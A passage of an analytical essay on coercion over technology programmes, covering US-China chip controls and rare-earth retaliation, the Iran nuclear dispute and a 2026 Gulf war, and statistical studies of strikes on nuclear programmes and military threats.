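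A second round began at the end of September 2025, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed control over foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met on 30 October and agreed that each side would suspend its newest measure for a year. China soon suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as well. The main American chip controls and China's licence requirements for the first seven rare earths stayed in place.

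### The remote-access rule

On 9 November 2026, a day before the first of these suspensions was due to lapse, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that Washington also formalised its side of the extension.

A week later the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap in its controls. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure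 of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington regards as likely smuggling routes.

China replied on 17 November. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of unjustifiably holding back Chinese high-tech industry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", but named no target or deadline, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

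China could have carried out this threat simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony lapse on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, five days after the rule took effect, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) links the decision to a meeting between Xi and Trump the week before and to a wish to avoid escalation.

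So far, the American rule stands and China has not used its best-known means of retaliation. It may value the truce more than access to rented chips, or it may be saving the minerals for a more important dispute. Extending the suspensions by only two months also reminds Washington of the threat. Each extension shows that China will hold back if relations are good, and the next expiry date serves as an implicit deadline.

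### How unrelated the minerals are

Whether the minerals count as an unrelated asset depends on whose programme is in dispute, and they are unrelated if it is China's. A car factory in Chicago contributes nothing to Chinese AI, so closing it by withholding the minerals can help the Chinese programme only if Washington decides to sell more chips.

But the United States also has an AI programme that China would like to slow, and some of the minerals are inputs to it. AI processors are made mostly of silicon and need little gallium or germanium. The data centres around them use more, for example in the optical links between machines. Germanium and the rare earth erbium both go into fibre-optic equipment. The rules that China announced in October 2025 targeted AI more directly, with a special review for exports of rare earths meant for advanced chips or for AI research with possible military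 uses. If China had enforced those rules strictly, it would have done roughly what the United States did to it in 2022.

The two programmes resemble the Indian and Pakistani nuclear sites of the 1980s, since each government can hurt the other in the same field. Export controls on minerals are less precise, however, because an exporter cannot easily tell whether a shipment of magnets will end up in a missile, a hard drive or a car. A control aimed at American AI would therefore hit many unrelated industries. This is partly an advantage for China, because carmakers also complain to Washington.

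### When punishment changed the decision

| Dispute | What the threatening state wanted | Decision on the technology | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish and Czech sites, 2008–09 | No American shield nearby | Cancelled, then replaced by a different shield | New intelligence on Iran, better interceptors |
| Danish frigates, 2015 | Denmark to stay out of the shield | Denmark went ahead | |
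| THAAD, 2016–17 | No battery in South Korea | Battery stayed; Seoul ruled out further steps | North Korean missile tests |
| Huawei in Canada, 2018–22 | Meng's release and no ban | Meng went home; Canada banned Huawei | Meng's deal with prosecutors |
| Huawei in Germany, 2019–24 | No exclusion | Slow, partial removal | Operators' costs |
| Chip controls, 2023–24 | Looser controls | The United States tightened them | Worry about Chinese AI |
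| Chip controls, 2025 | Looser controls | H20 sales resumed; the newest rule suspended | Nvidia's lobbying, the tariff dispute |

No government in these cases gave up a technology policy it considered central because a rival had hurt another sector. Several gave up something smaller or more recent. South Korea ruled out missile-defence batteries it had not ordered. The United States suspended a month-old rule and lifted a three-month-old block on a chip. In the earlier arithmetic, each concession was worth little to the government that made it, so even moderate threatened harm could exceed its value.

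The size of the economic harm only partly explains whether retaliation worked. South Korea stood to lose 0.5 percent of its GDP but kept the THAAD battery because North Korea's missiles worried it more. The rare earth controls probably cost the United States a far smaller share of GDP and won more concessions. Factories ran short within weeks and had nowhere else to buy, while Seoul could wait for tourists to return. Unlike the measures over THAAD, the controls were also official and had dates attached, so Washington could see what it would get for a concession and whether China had delivered.

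Punishment hardened policy most clearly where it seemed to confirm the fear behind the policy. Canadian and German critics of Huawei had argued that dependence on Chinese equipment would expose their countries to pressure from Beijing. The detention of two Canadians and the remark about cars helped them make that case. China's leaders could draw a similar lesson from the American chip controls, and they have spent heavily to build a chip industry that needs no American parts.

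Using such a threat also gives the target a reason to reduce its dependence on the country making it. In July 2025, three months after China began requiring licences for some rare earth exports, the Pentagon agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep most of its leverage for some time. But if China expects that leverage to shrink, it has less reason to save it for later.

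## Iran's nuclear programme and attacks across the Gulf

Unlike the disputes over missile shields, Huawei and chips, the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has led to fighting. Since 2010 it has spread from a hall of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, to banks, tankers, oil plants, gas terminals and data centres. It has been a war since February 2026. Iran is the programme's owner, and the United States and Israel are the challengers. Iran says that it enriches uranium for power stations and does not want a bomb. The challengers worry because the same machines can enrich uranium for either purpose.

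### Sabotage, sanctions and the first threats to Hormuz

The earliest attacks were on the programme itself. In June 2010 a security firm in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had infected the controls of the enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuges there normally turned a little over 1,000 times a second. Stuxnet sped them up to about 1,400, slowed them almost to a stop, and hid the changes from the operators. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, according to outside estimates, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

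Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers also killed four Iranian scientists, two of them with magnetic bombs that passing motorcyclists stuck to their cars. A month after the last killing, a motorcyclist in Delhi stuck a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car, wounding the defence attaché's wife. Israel blamed Iran, which denied it. If Iran was responsible, it had retaliated in kind, which Schelling thought was the easiest form of reprisal to understand.

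Sanctions extended the dispute to Iranian assets outside the nuclear programme. At the end of 2011 the United States began to penalise foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in January 2012 the European Union agreed to stop buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

Iran had tried to deter the oil sanctions. On 27 December 2011 its first vice-president warned that if they went ahead, not a drop of oil would pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman that tankers use to leave the Gulf. The EU agreed its embargo four weeks later, and the strait stayed open. Closing it would have stopped Iran's remaining exports too, and the US government had called closure a red line.

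Iran seems to have retaliated with cyberattacks instead. From December 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, at times locking out hundreds of thousands of customers. In August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, although the oil kept flowing. A leaked American intelligence memo from 2013 suggested that Iran had learned from a similar attack on its own oil industry a few months earlier.

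These cyberattacks were badly designed as a way to coerce anyone over the sanctions. Nobody offered to end them in return for lighter sanctions. Iran denied involvement, and the group that claimed the bank attacks said it would stop if an anti-Islamic film was removed from YouTube.

### The 2015 deal and the attacks of 2019

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. In return, the six powers lifted their sanctions over its nuclear programme.

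The deal is the best evidence in this dispute that harm to unrelated assets can limit a programme. But Iran had more than doubled its centrifuges while the sanctions were tightening, and it agreed only after Washington accepted that Iran could keep some of them. The sanctions raised the harm Iran could expect if it refused, and the smaller demand reduced what it had to give up.

President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. His withdrawal made American promises to lift sanctions in return for nuclear concessions less credible.

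That December, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, warned that if the United States stopped Iranian oil exports, no oil would leave the Gulf. In May and June 2019, after Washington tried to end those exports completely, explosions damaged six commercial ships near the strait. On 14 September, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and its Khurais oilfield. The attack cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the country's total and 5 percent of the world's supply. Oil prices rose about 15 percent on the next trading day, but Saudi Arabia restored its output within weeks.

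Governments admitted to almost none of these attacks, and the evidence against them varies.

| Date | Target | Relation to the programme | Who is thought responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Natanz centrifuges (Stuxnet) | The programme itself | The United States and Israel, according to anonymous American officials; neither has admitted it |
| 2010–12 | Four scientists | Mostly inputs | Probably Israel, which did not comment; Washington denied any part |
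| 2011–13 | Websites of 46 American financial companies | The challenger's other assets | Contractors for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a 2016 US indictment that no court has tested |
| 2012 | Saudi Aramco's computers | A third party's asset | Probably Iran, according to American officials; no charges |
| May–June 2019 | Six commercial ships | Third parties' assets | Probably Iran; the US navy filmed Guards removing an unexploded mine from one |
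| September 2019 | Abqaiq and Khurais | A third party's assets | Almost certainly Iran; the UN found that the missiles were of Iranian origin, though Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack |

The 2019 attacks did not persuade Washington to lift the sanctions, but they made its Gulf partners more cautious. The United Arab Emirates sent officials to Tehran that summer to discuss maritime security, and Saudi Arabia restored diplomatic relations with Iran in 2023. Trump did not bomb Iran in response to the Abqaiq attack, which may have shown the Gulf states how little they could rely on American protection. Iran also began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which requires little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

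### Twelve days in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. Nine days later American bombers dropped fourteen of their largest conventional bombs on Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear site at Isfahan.

Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but its reply to the United States was small. After giving warning, it fired fourteen missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. It pointed out that the number matched the number of bombs the United States had dropped. Iran's parliament backed closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the government left it open and did not attack the Gulf's oil and gas plants. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

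By matching the number, Iran signalled to Washington that it considered the exchange finished. This may also have suggested that bombing Iran was fairly safe. The strikes had not settled the nuclear question. Iran had beforehand held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Some of it was reportedly in an undamaged underground facility, and Iran refused to let inspectors visit the bombed sites.

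### The closure of Hormuz

American and Israeli aircraft attacked again on 28 February 2026, during talks on the nuclear programme. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the first people they killed. In the following days they bombed Natanz and what Israel called a secret underground weapons site, along with hundreds of targets unrelated to uranium.

Within hours the Revolutionary Guards were radioing ships that nobody could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas. Iran deterred ships without physically blocking the strait. It hit a few tankers, jammed satellite navigation and later laid mines. From 5 March insurers withdrew the cover that shipowners need. By then traffic had already fallen, first by 70 percent and then almost to nothing.

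Iran also attacked the states on the other side of the Gulf. Besides American bases, it hit airports, hotels and energy sites, including Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery and Qatar's gas complex at Ras Laffan. An analysis of satellite images found no apparent damage at Ras Laffan before Qatar shut it down, so the danger of another attack may have reduced the world's gas supply more than the drones did. Iran said that any country that let others use its territory to attack Iran was a legitimate target. The governments of the countries it hit replied that they were not part of the war. Several of these countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, later attacked Iran in return.

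By late March Trump was threatening to destroy Iran's power plants unless it reopened the strait. The challenger was now threatening one asset unrelated to enrichment in order to recover another such asset.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Price of Brent crude oil | Over $100 a barrel on 8 March, with a peak of $126 |
| Ships stranded in the Gulf on 21 April | About 2,000, with 20,000 sailors |
| Sailors killed near the strait by 11 November | At least 25 |
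| Damage to American bases in the first six months | 274 structures at 24 sites; repair estimates run from $5 billion to $15 billion |
| American military spending on the war by November | $48.3 billion |
| Iranian crude exports stopped by the American blockade by mid-October | $25 billion, by the US military's count |

The blockade in the last row began on 13 April, when the US Navy started turning back ships travelling to and from Iranian ports. That month Iran's central bank warned of 180 percent inflation, two million more unemployed and economic collapse within weeks, according to the monitoring service Global Trade Alert. The economy suffered badly, but Iran did not give up enrichment.

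### Were the data centres military targets?

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes fires and the failure of banking apps across a region of 50 million people. Another attack early that month damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain, and the Guards struck Amazon there again in July.

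Muhammad Saad's article argues that the sites had become military. The Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to phase out Huawei equipment and divest from Chinese technology to get American chips, a condition Saad calls a loyalty test. Saad also cites press reports that American forces used Claude, an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. On this view, the cloud that served the Gulf's banks also supported the selection of bombing targets. The Guards later published a list of 29 technology targets in the region.

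The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the targeting work ran in the buildings that were hit. Amazon's cloud runs in data centres around the world, and US rules normally keep military data out of foreign commercial sites. If the work ran on computers in Virginia, damage to two buildings in the UAE would not have interrupted it.

Whether a strike is lawful also depends on the particular building. By the usual definition, an object is a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive in relation to that advantage. Cloud customers can pay to keep copies of their work in several places, and an army is more likely to do so than a small shop. A strike on one site may therefore stop the shop's payments without interrupting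 the army's software.

Outsiders can't easily establish whether those particular buildings contributed to military work, because only Amazon and its customers know what was running on the machines in March, and both have reasons to keep it secret. The harm to civilian services is clear, but the military contribution remains unproven. Either way, the buildings were unrelated assets in the dispute over Iran's uranium.

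The attacks may have been intended to influence the Gulf governments as much as Washington. According to Saad, those governments had privately expressed concern about the war. They had also staked much of their plan for an economy after oil on becoming a centre for AI, and attacks on data centres may lead investors to build future ones elsewhere.

### A Chinese ship and a mistaken report

In the spring of 2026, the war nearly widened by mistake. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept it, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026).

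The report was wrong, and the boarding did not take place. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The software and the analyst, who had misidentified the cargo, were both at fault. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relayed the story to the shipping industry, whose crews would have been directly affected by any such raid.

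If the boarding had gone ahead, the Americans would have seized the unrelated property of a nuclear-armed third party, believing it to be an input to a nuclear programme. A challenger's judgement of how closely a target is tied to the programme depends on the accuracy of its intelligence, which it has little time to check during a war. AI can make this worse by producing a plausible report faster than anyone can verify it.

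Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The boarding could have started a dangerous confrontation, but it was many steps from nuclear war. The United States made a similar mistake in 1993, when it insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China angrily demanded an apology but did not use force. A raid by armed troops in the middle of a war might have gone worse, especially if a sailor had died.

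### Ceasefires that did not hold

The first ceasefire, of 8 April, was supposed to last two weeks and reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, the American blockade followed, and each side was soon stopping the other's trade. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely, but both blockades continued.

On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. It extended the ceasefire by 60 days, reopened the strait and began nuclear negotiations, according to The Irish Times' *What is in the US-Iran deal* (2026). It left the fate of the nuclear programme to those negotiations, as Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (2026). The United States lifted its blockade on 18 June, and oil tankers sailed through the strait, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). In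 effect, the two sides exchanged the reopening of the strait for the end of the blockade, both unrelated to the nuclear programme, and postponed the nuclear dispute that had led to the war.

The peace lasted a week. On 25 June an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the strait, causing no casualties or major damage. According to Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026), this attack began the strikes and counterstrikes that destroyed the agreement.

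The memorandum required Iran to make "its best efforts" to ensure safe passage, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2026) finds that the two governments understood this wording in fundamentally different ways. Trump expected traffic to return to what it had been before the war. Iran had set up an authority to control the strait and warned ships to use only the routes that the authority had approved. The ship it hit on 25 June was off the coast of Oman. A demand to reopen a strait does not specify how fully it must reopen, just as Schelling's demand to "go back" does not specify how far.

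Iran attacked three more ships in early July, and on 8 July Trump declared the agreement over. American forces struck 80 targets, including a nuclear power plant construction site, and Iran fired at American bases in the Gulf. The United States also reimposed its blockade in response to the attacks on shipping, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A lull followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two major diplomatic efforts since February had produced pauses but no lasting agreement.

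Fighting resumed in early September, and on 26 September Trump rejected an Iranian offer of a seven-day ceasefire. On 8 October he ruled out new strikes before the American elections of 3 November, citing productive talks. Iran turned down a Qatari peace plan at the end of the month and an American counterproposal a few days later. It wanted the blockade lifted and reparations paid before it would reopen the strait to its enemies.

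In November American forces made several small strikes on Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait, and Iran attacked radars in Bahrain. In the second half of the month Iran hit at least 15 commercial ships trying to leave under American protection. The war was still going on in early December.

### New threats and new pipelines

Iran threatened more targets while diplomatic talks continued. In July a member of Iran's parliament warned that the country might invade Kuwait and Bahrain if American troops landed on its soil, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's Kuwait threat signals a dangerous new phase in Middle East conflict*. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the target list for another round of fighting was broader and might include Gulf energy sites and AI facilities. Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) describes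 this as an attempt to turn Iran's vulnerability into leverage, at the risk of provoking the attack Iran wants to prevent. Officials also spoke in October of detailed Iranian plans to cut the Gulf's undersea internet cables.

Iran says that any strikes it made would be a response to attacks. *Inside Iran's expanding target bank* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents a widening range of targets as possible retaliation for further American and Israeli strikes. Rezaei added in November that Iran would hit American bases in Europe if the United States launched attacks from them. These deterrent threats have a clear condition, but the implied assurance that Iran will not strike if it is not attacked is less clear, because Iran was attacking tankers in the same weeks.

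The Gulf states are trying to reduce their exposure to threats against the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the strait. Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea can carry about 7 million barrels a day, and one across the UAE to the port of Fujairah can carry at least 1.5 million, though both were already in use. Ness (2026), in *The Postwar Threat to Gulf Energy Infrastructure*, expects the new pipelines being built to reduce Iran's leverage over the strait, but points out that missiles, drones and saboteurs can reach pipelines too. Drones hit two pumping stations on the Saudi line in May 2019. Oil that reaches the Red Sea may also have to pass the Houthis, who have attacked shipping linked to Saudi Arabia.

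Iran's hold on the oil trade had already loosened by October. In the week to the 18th, Middle Eastern exports by all routes averaged more than 24 million barrels a day, slightly above the level before the war. About 14 million of these went through Hormuz, or 82 percent of the earlier flow. Shipping remained expensive and dangerous, though, and in mid-November commercial traffic in the strait was still about 65 percent below normal. (The first figure measures oil, and the second includes other kinds of ship.)

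In the longer run, the war may reduce the value of the asset Iran is threatening. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) argues that the war is speeding up the world's move to electricity and draining the reserves that Gulf states set aside to adapt. Iran therefore has a reason to use its leverage before it fades, as China does with its rare earths.

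### Whether threats to the Gulf deterred an attack

For years, Iran's threats of retaliation across the Gulf probably helped deter a strike on its nuclear programme. Iran could hit far more in return than Iraq could when Israel bombed Osirak. In December 2011 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, said publicly that a strike might delay Iran's programme by only a year or two and could bring attacks on American ships and bases and damage a fragile world economy. But he cited the short delay as well as the risks, and Washington might have accepted the same risks for a delay of twenty years.

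The timing of Israel's attack in 2025 is better evidence that the ability to retaliate mattered. For two decades Iran's most direct threat to Israeli cities had been the rockets of Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon. In the autumn of 2024 Israel destroyed much of that arsenal and killed Hezbollah's leader. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites eight or nine months later, and Hezbollah did not join the fighting. By then Israel had also weakened Iran's air defences, and Iran was enriching more uranium, so the loss of the rockets was not the only change.

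Iran's threat to the Gulf failed to deter the United States in 2026, although American leaders knew about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned Trump before the war that Iran might close Hormuz. Trump acknowledged the warning, but told advisers that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait and that the American military could reopen it if necessary. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the asset was valuable enough to deter an attack, but Trump underestimated the chance of losing it. Iran's restraint in June 2025 had given him some reason to think the risk was low.

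The Gulf states took the threat more seriously, but they could not veto the war. Saudi Arabia closed its airspace to American and Israeli attackers, and Iran bombed it anyway. This gave third parties little assurance that staying out would protect them, and a Gulf government that expects to be attacked either way may as well cooperate with Washington. However, The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reports that these governments had lost faith in the American security guarantee by June, which helped Iran as it asserted control over Hormuz.

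Threats may have had more effect once Iran had shown that it would carry them out. Trump's October pause came when oil prices and the war were hurting his party. An earlier decision to call off a major attack was reportedly due to a shortage of missile interceptors. Both decisions suggest that the danger to the Gulf restrained the United States a little in the autumn, though neither amounted to peace.

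### Whether the attacks shortened the war

The attacks across the Gulf seem to have produced pauses in the conflict. Reopening Hormuz was a central term of both the April ceasefire and the June memorandum, and in June the United States lifted its blockade and eased oil sanctions without first settling the nuclear dispute. Trump probably would not have accepted that if the oil had been flowing.

But the attacks also gave the two sides something new to fight about. According to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), a war that began as an effort to weaken Iran's missile forces and destroy what was left of its nuclear programme had become an open-ended fight over the Strait of Hormuz. The June agreement collapsed because of a dispute over shipping, not the nuclear programme. Attacks on Gulf states also brought some of them into the war, as the blockade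 of the island did in the imagined dispute over AI.

The attacks on the Gulf have probably made the war longer, as the comparison with 2025 also suggests. In 2025 Iran spared the Gulf's economy and the fighting ended in twelve days, while the 2026 war, in which Iran attacked that economy from the first week, has lasted more than nine months. But the two wars also differed in other ways, most importantly in that the second began with the killing of Iran's leader, after which Iran's government may have thought restraint suicidal. Without the closure of Hormuz, the United States might also have kept bombing through April.

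### How much of the war was about the nuclear programme

Without Iran's nuclear programme, there would probably have been no war in February 2026. The attack interrupted talks about the programme, which had already been the target of sanctions, sabotage and strikes. Four days before the war, Trump told Congress that Iran had restarted the programme, although he had earlier said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify what Iran was doing with its uranium, but the agency had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon.

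Yet the opening attack went far beyond the programme. On the day it began, Trump said its purpose was regime change and mentioned Iran's support for armed groups and its killing of protesters, as well as the nuclear danger. After that, the Iranian government had little reason to think that giving up its uranium would save it. Tariq Aziz had concluded the same about Iraq in the 1990s.

By the summer the daily fighting was about ships, and neither side was fighting mainly over enrichment. In August the Institute for the Study of War listed what it took to be Iran's aims: recognition of its control over Hormuz, a weaker American will to fight, restored deterrence, and a split between the Arab states and the challengers. The list did not include the nuclear programme. Washington still cared about the programme, and in late September Trump doubted that Tehran would ever meet his nuclear demands.

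The nuclear programme therefore explains the dispute that escalated, but not most of what the two sides have done since March. The programme is still in dispute. In October Iran called its nuclear policy unchangeable, and the two governments have still not agreed on what should happen to the enriched uranium.

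## Datasets, war games and survey experiments

Iran's ability to strike targets in the Gulf seems to have restrained Washington for years, but it did not in February 2026. One country's history is not enough to establish which outcome is more typical, so researchers have compared many disputes statistically and studied how volunteers respond to fictional ones.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

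*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other state before, if that state was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation and concern about international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

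The estimate for earlier fighting is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. Values from about 0.9 to 4.8 would fit the data reasonably well, so past fighting very probably goes with a higher risk of attack, but it is unclear how much higher. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figures. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but another researcher might still disagree about which plans were serious.

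The finding about retaliation seems to clash with the crisis of 1994, when William Perry rejected a strike on Yongbyon because of what North Korea might do to the South. Fuhrmann also writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military costs. The clash may arise because the dataset counts serious consideration of a strike, which includes 1994 because the Pentagon planned to bomb Yongbyon. If the danger to Seoul stopped that plan at the last moment, an analysis that groups plans with strikes will miss that effect. Counting only the strikes would avoid the problem but leave very few cases.

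Many of the strikes also took place during wars. The Allies attacked a heavy water plant in Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. A state at war with the programme's owner is already suffering much of the harm that the owner can do, so p and q in the earlier arithmetic are almost equal and a threat to retaliate adds little. Such threats could work well in peacetime and still appear ineffective in data that combine peacetime and wartime cases.

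An owner's military strength is also hard to interpret. Long-range missiles make a rival more dangerous to attack, but they would also make its bomb more frightening. If the first effect discourages an attack and the second encourages one, the two may cancel out in the data even though deterrence is working. Researchers often measure strength with an index of population, steel output, energy use and military size, which doesn't reflect the fact that North Korea has artillery within range of Seoul.

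Some leaders have also said they worried about condemnation. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, according to the memoir that Fuhrmann quotes. He declined. Israel then bombed the reactor, and few leaders objected. Worry about condemnation can therefore stop one challenger without protecting the programme from another.

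The findings about rivalry and autocracy fit the historical cases better. All the strikes on states without nuclear weapons in Fuhrmann's survey hit non-democracies, although several democracies had considered or built a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war, even though Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to consider normal relations. Iran was autocratic, had clashed violently with both Israel and the United States, and opposed them on most regional questions.

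### How much time the attacks gained

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether bombing nuclear facilities slows the spread of nuclear weapons. They counted only state-authorised force against facilities related to a weapons programme, used with the aim of delaying a bomb. That aim can be hard to establish. When Iraq bombed the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s, it was also bombing factories and other economic targets, so the Bushehr raids may have had little to do with delaying a bomb.

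The physical results of the better-known strikes varied widely, by Fuhrmann's account:

| Date | Target | Attacker | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Heavy water plant in Norway | Britain and its allies | A commando raid failed; later bombing cost a few months' production |
| 1980 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Iran | Minor damage |
| 1984 onwards | Bushehr power station, Iran | Iraq | Damage that varied from raid to raid |
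| 1991 | Nuclear sites across Iraq | United States | Heavy damage at some; others escaped because Washington did not know about them |
| 1993 | Zaafaraniyah enrichment site, Iraq | United States | A serious setback to one method of enrichment |
| 2007 | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israel | Heavy damage; Syria bulldozed the remains |

Damage to a building is easier to measure than delay to a programme. The delay depends on how fast the work would have gone without the attack and on whether the owner puts more effort into it afterwards. Estimates of the effect of Israel's raid on Osirak range from a delay of many years to faster growth in a secret programme.

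Attackers also choose targets they expect to be able to destroy. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would halt most of the work when Israel attacked them in 1981 and 2007. Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have had to destroy, and thought an attack on Iran much less likely to succeed. An average of past strikes would therefore exaggerate what bombing could do to a typical programme. The same bias probably applies to threats, since a challenger has little reason to make one it expects the owner to ignore.

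### How often military threats work

In 2011 the political scientist Todd Sechser published a dataset of 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something from another and threatened military force. The target met all the demands in about 41 percent of cases. That is higher than any of Pauly's three figures for American threats, partly because the two sources cover different states and periods.

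Sechser and Fuhrmann used these data in 2013 to test whether nuclear weapons make a state's threats more effective. They used a stricter definition of success, counting a threat as successful only if the target gave way without much fighting. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and other states about 32 percent. Nuclear states may demand more or face more stubborn targets, so the lower rate does not establish that nuclear weapons weaken threats. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states.

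Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat works better if the challenger can seize the thing in dispute, or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well. A threat against an unrelated asset fails the first, since capturing a port does not give the challenger control of a laboratory, but it can meet the second. A large country can hold up a smaller one's cars at customs for months with little loss, whereas a nuclear strike on a city would do the attacker great harm even if nobody fired back. Their theory gives some reason to expect more from trade pressure than from threats against cities, at least when the challenger is trying to compel a change and the demand is small.

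Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons in the same year, from a study of 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, including those over Berlin and Cuba. The side with the larger arsenal got its way in more than half of its confrontations, and the side with the smaller one in about one in six. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the statistics, which have 52 entries for the 20 crises because each pair of states appears once from each side and some crises involve several pairs.

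The two studies also measure different things. Most states in Sechser's data threatened an opponent that had no nuclear weapons, while both sides in Kroenig's crises had them. Kroenig also counts which side won, and a state can win by deterring its opponent. In their 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann still argue that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence but seldom for compellence. If they are right, an arsenal would help a state protect its own programme more than stop another state's. The Soviet hints of 1969 are a possible exception, though China conceded only a meeting.

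Deciding whether a threat succeeded also requires knowing what the state making it wanted. The Berlin ultimatum failed to win its stated demands, but it may have partly succeeded if Khrushchev mainly wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Such doubts are especially common when a state threatens an asset unrelated to the programme, because its public demand may not mention the programme.

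### The states that never started

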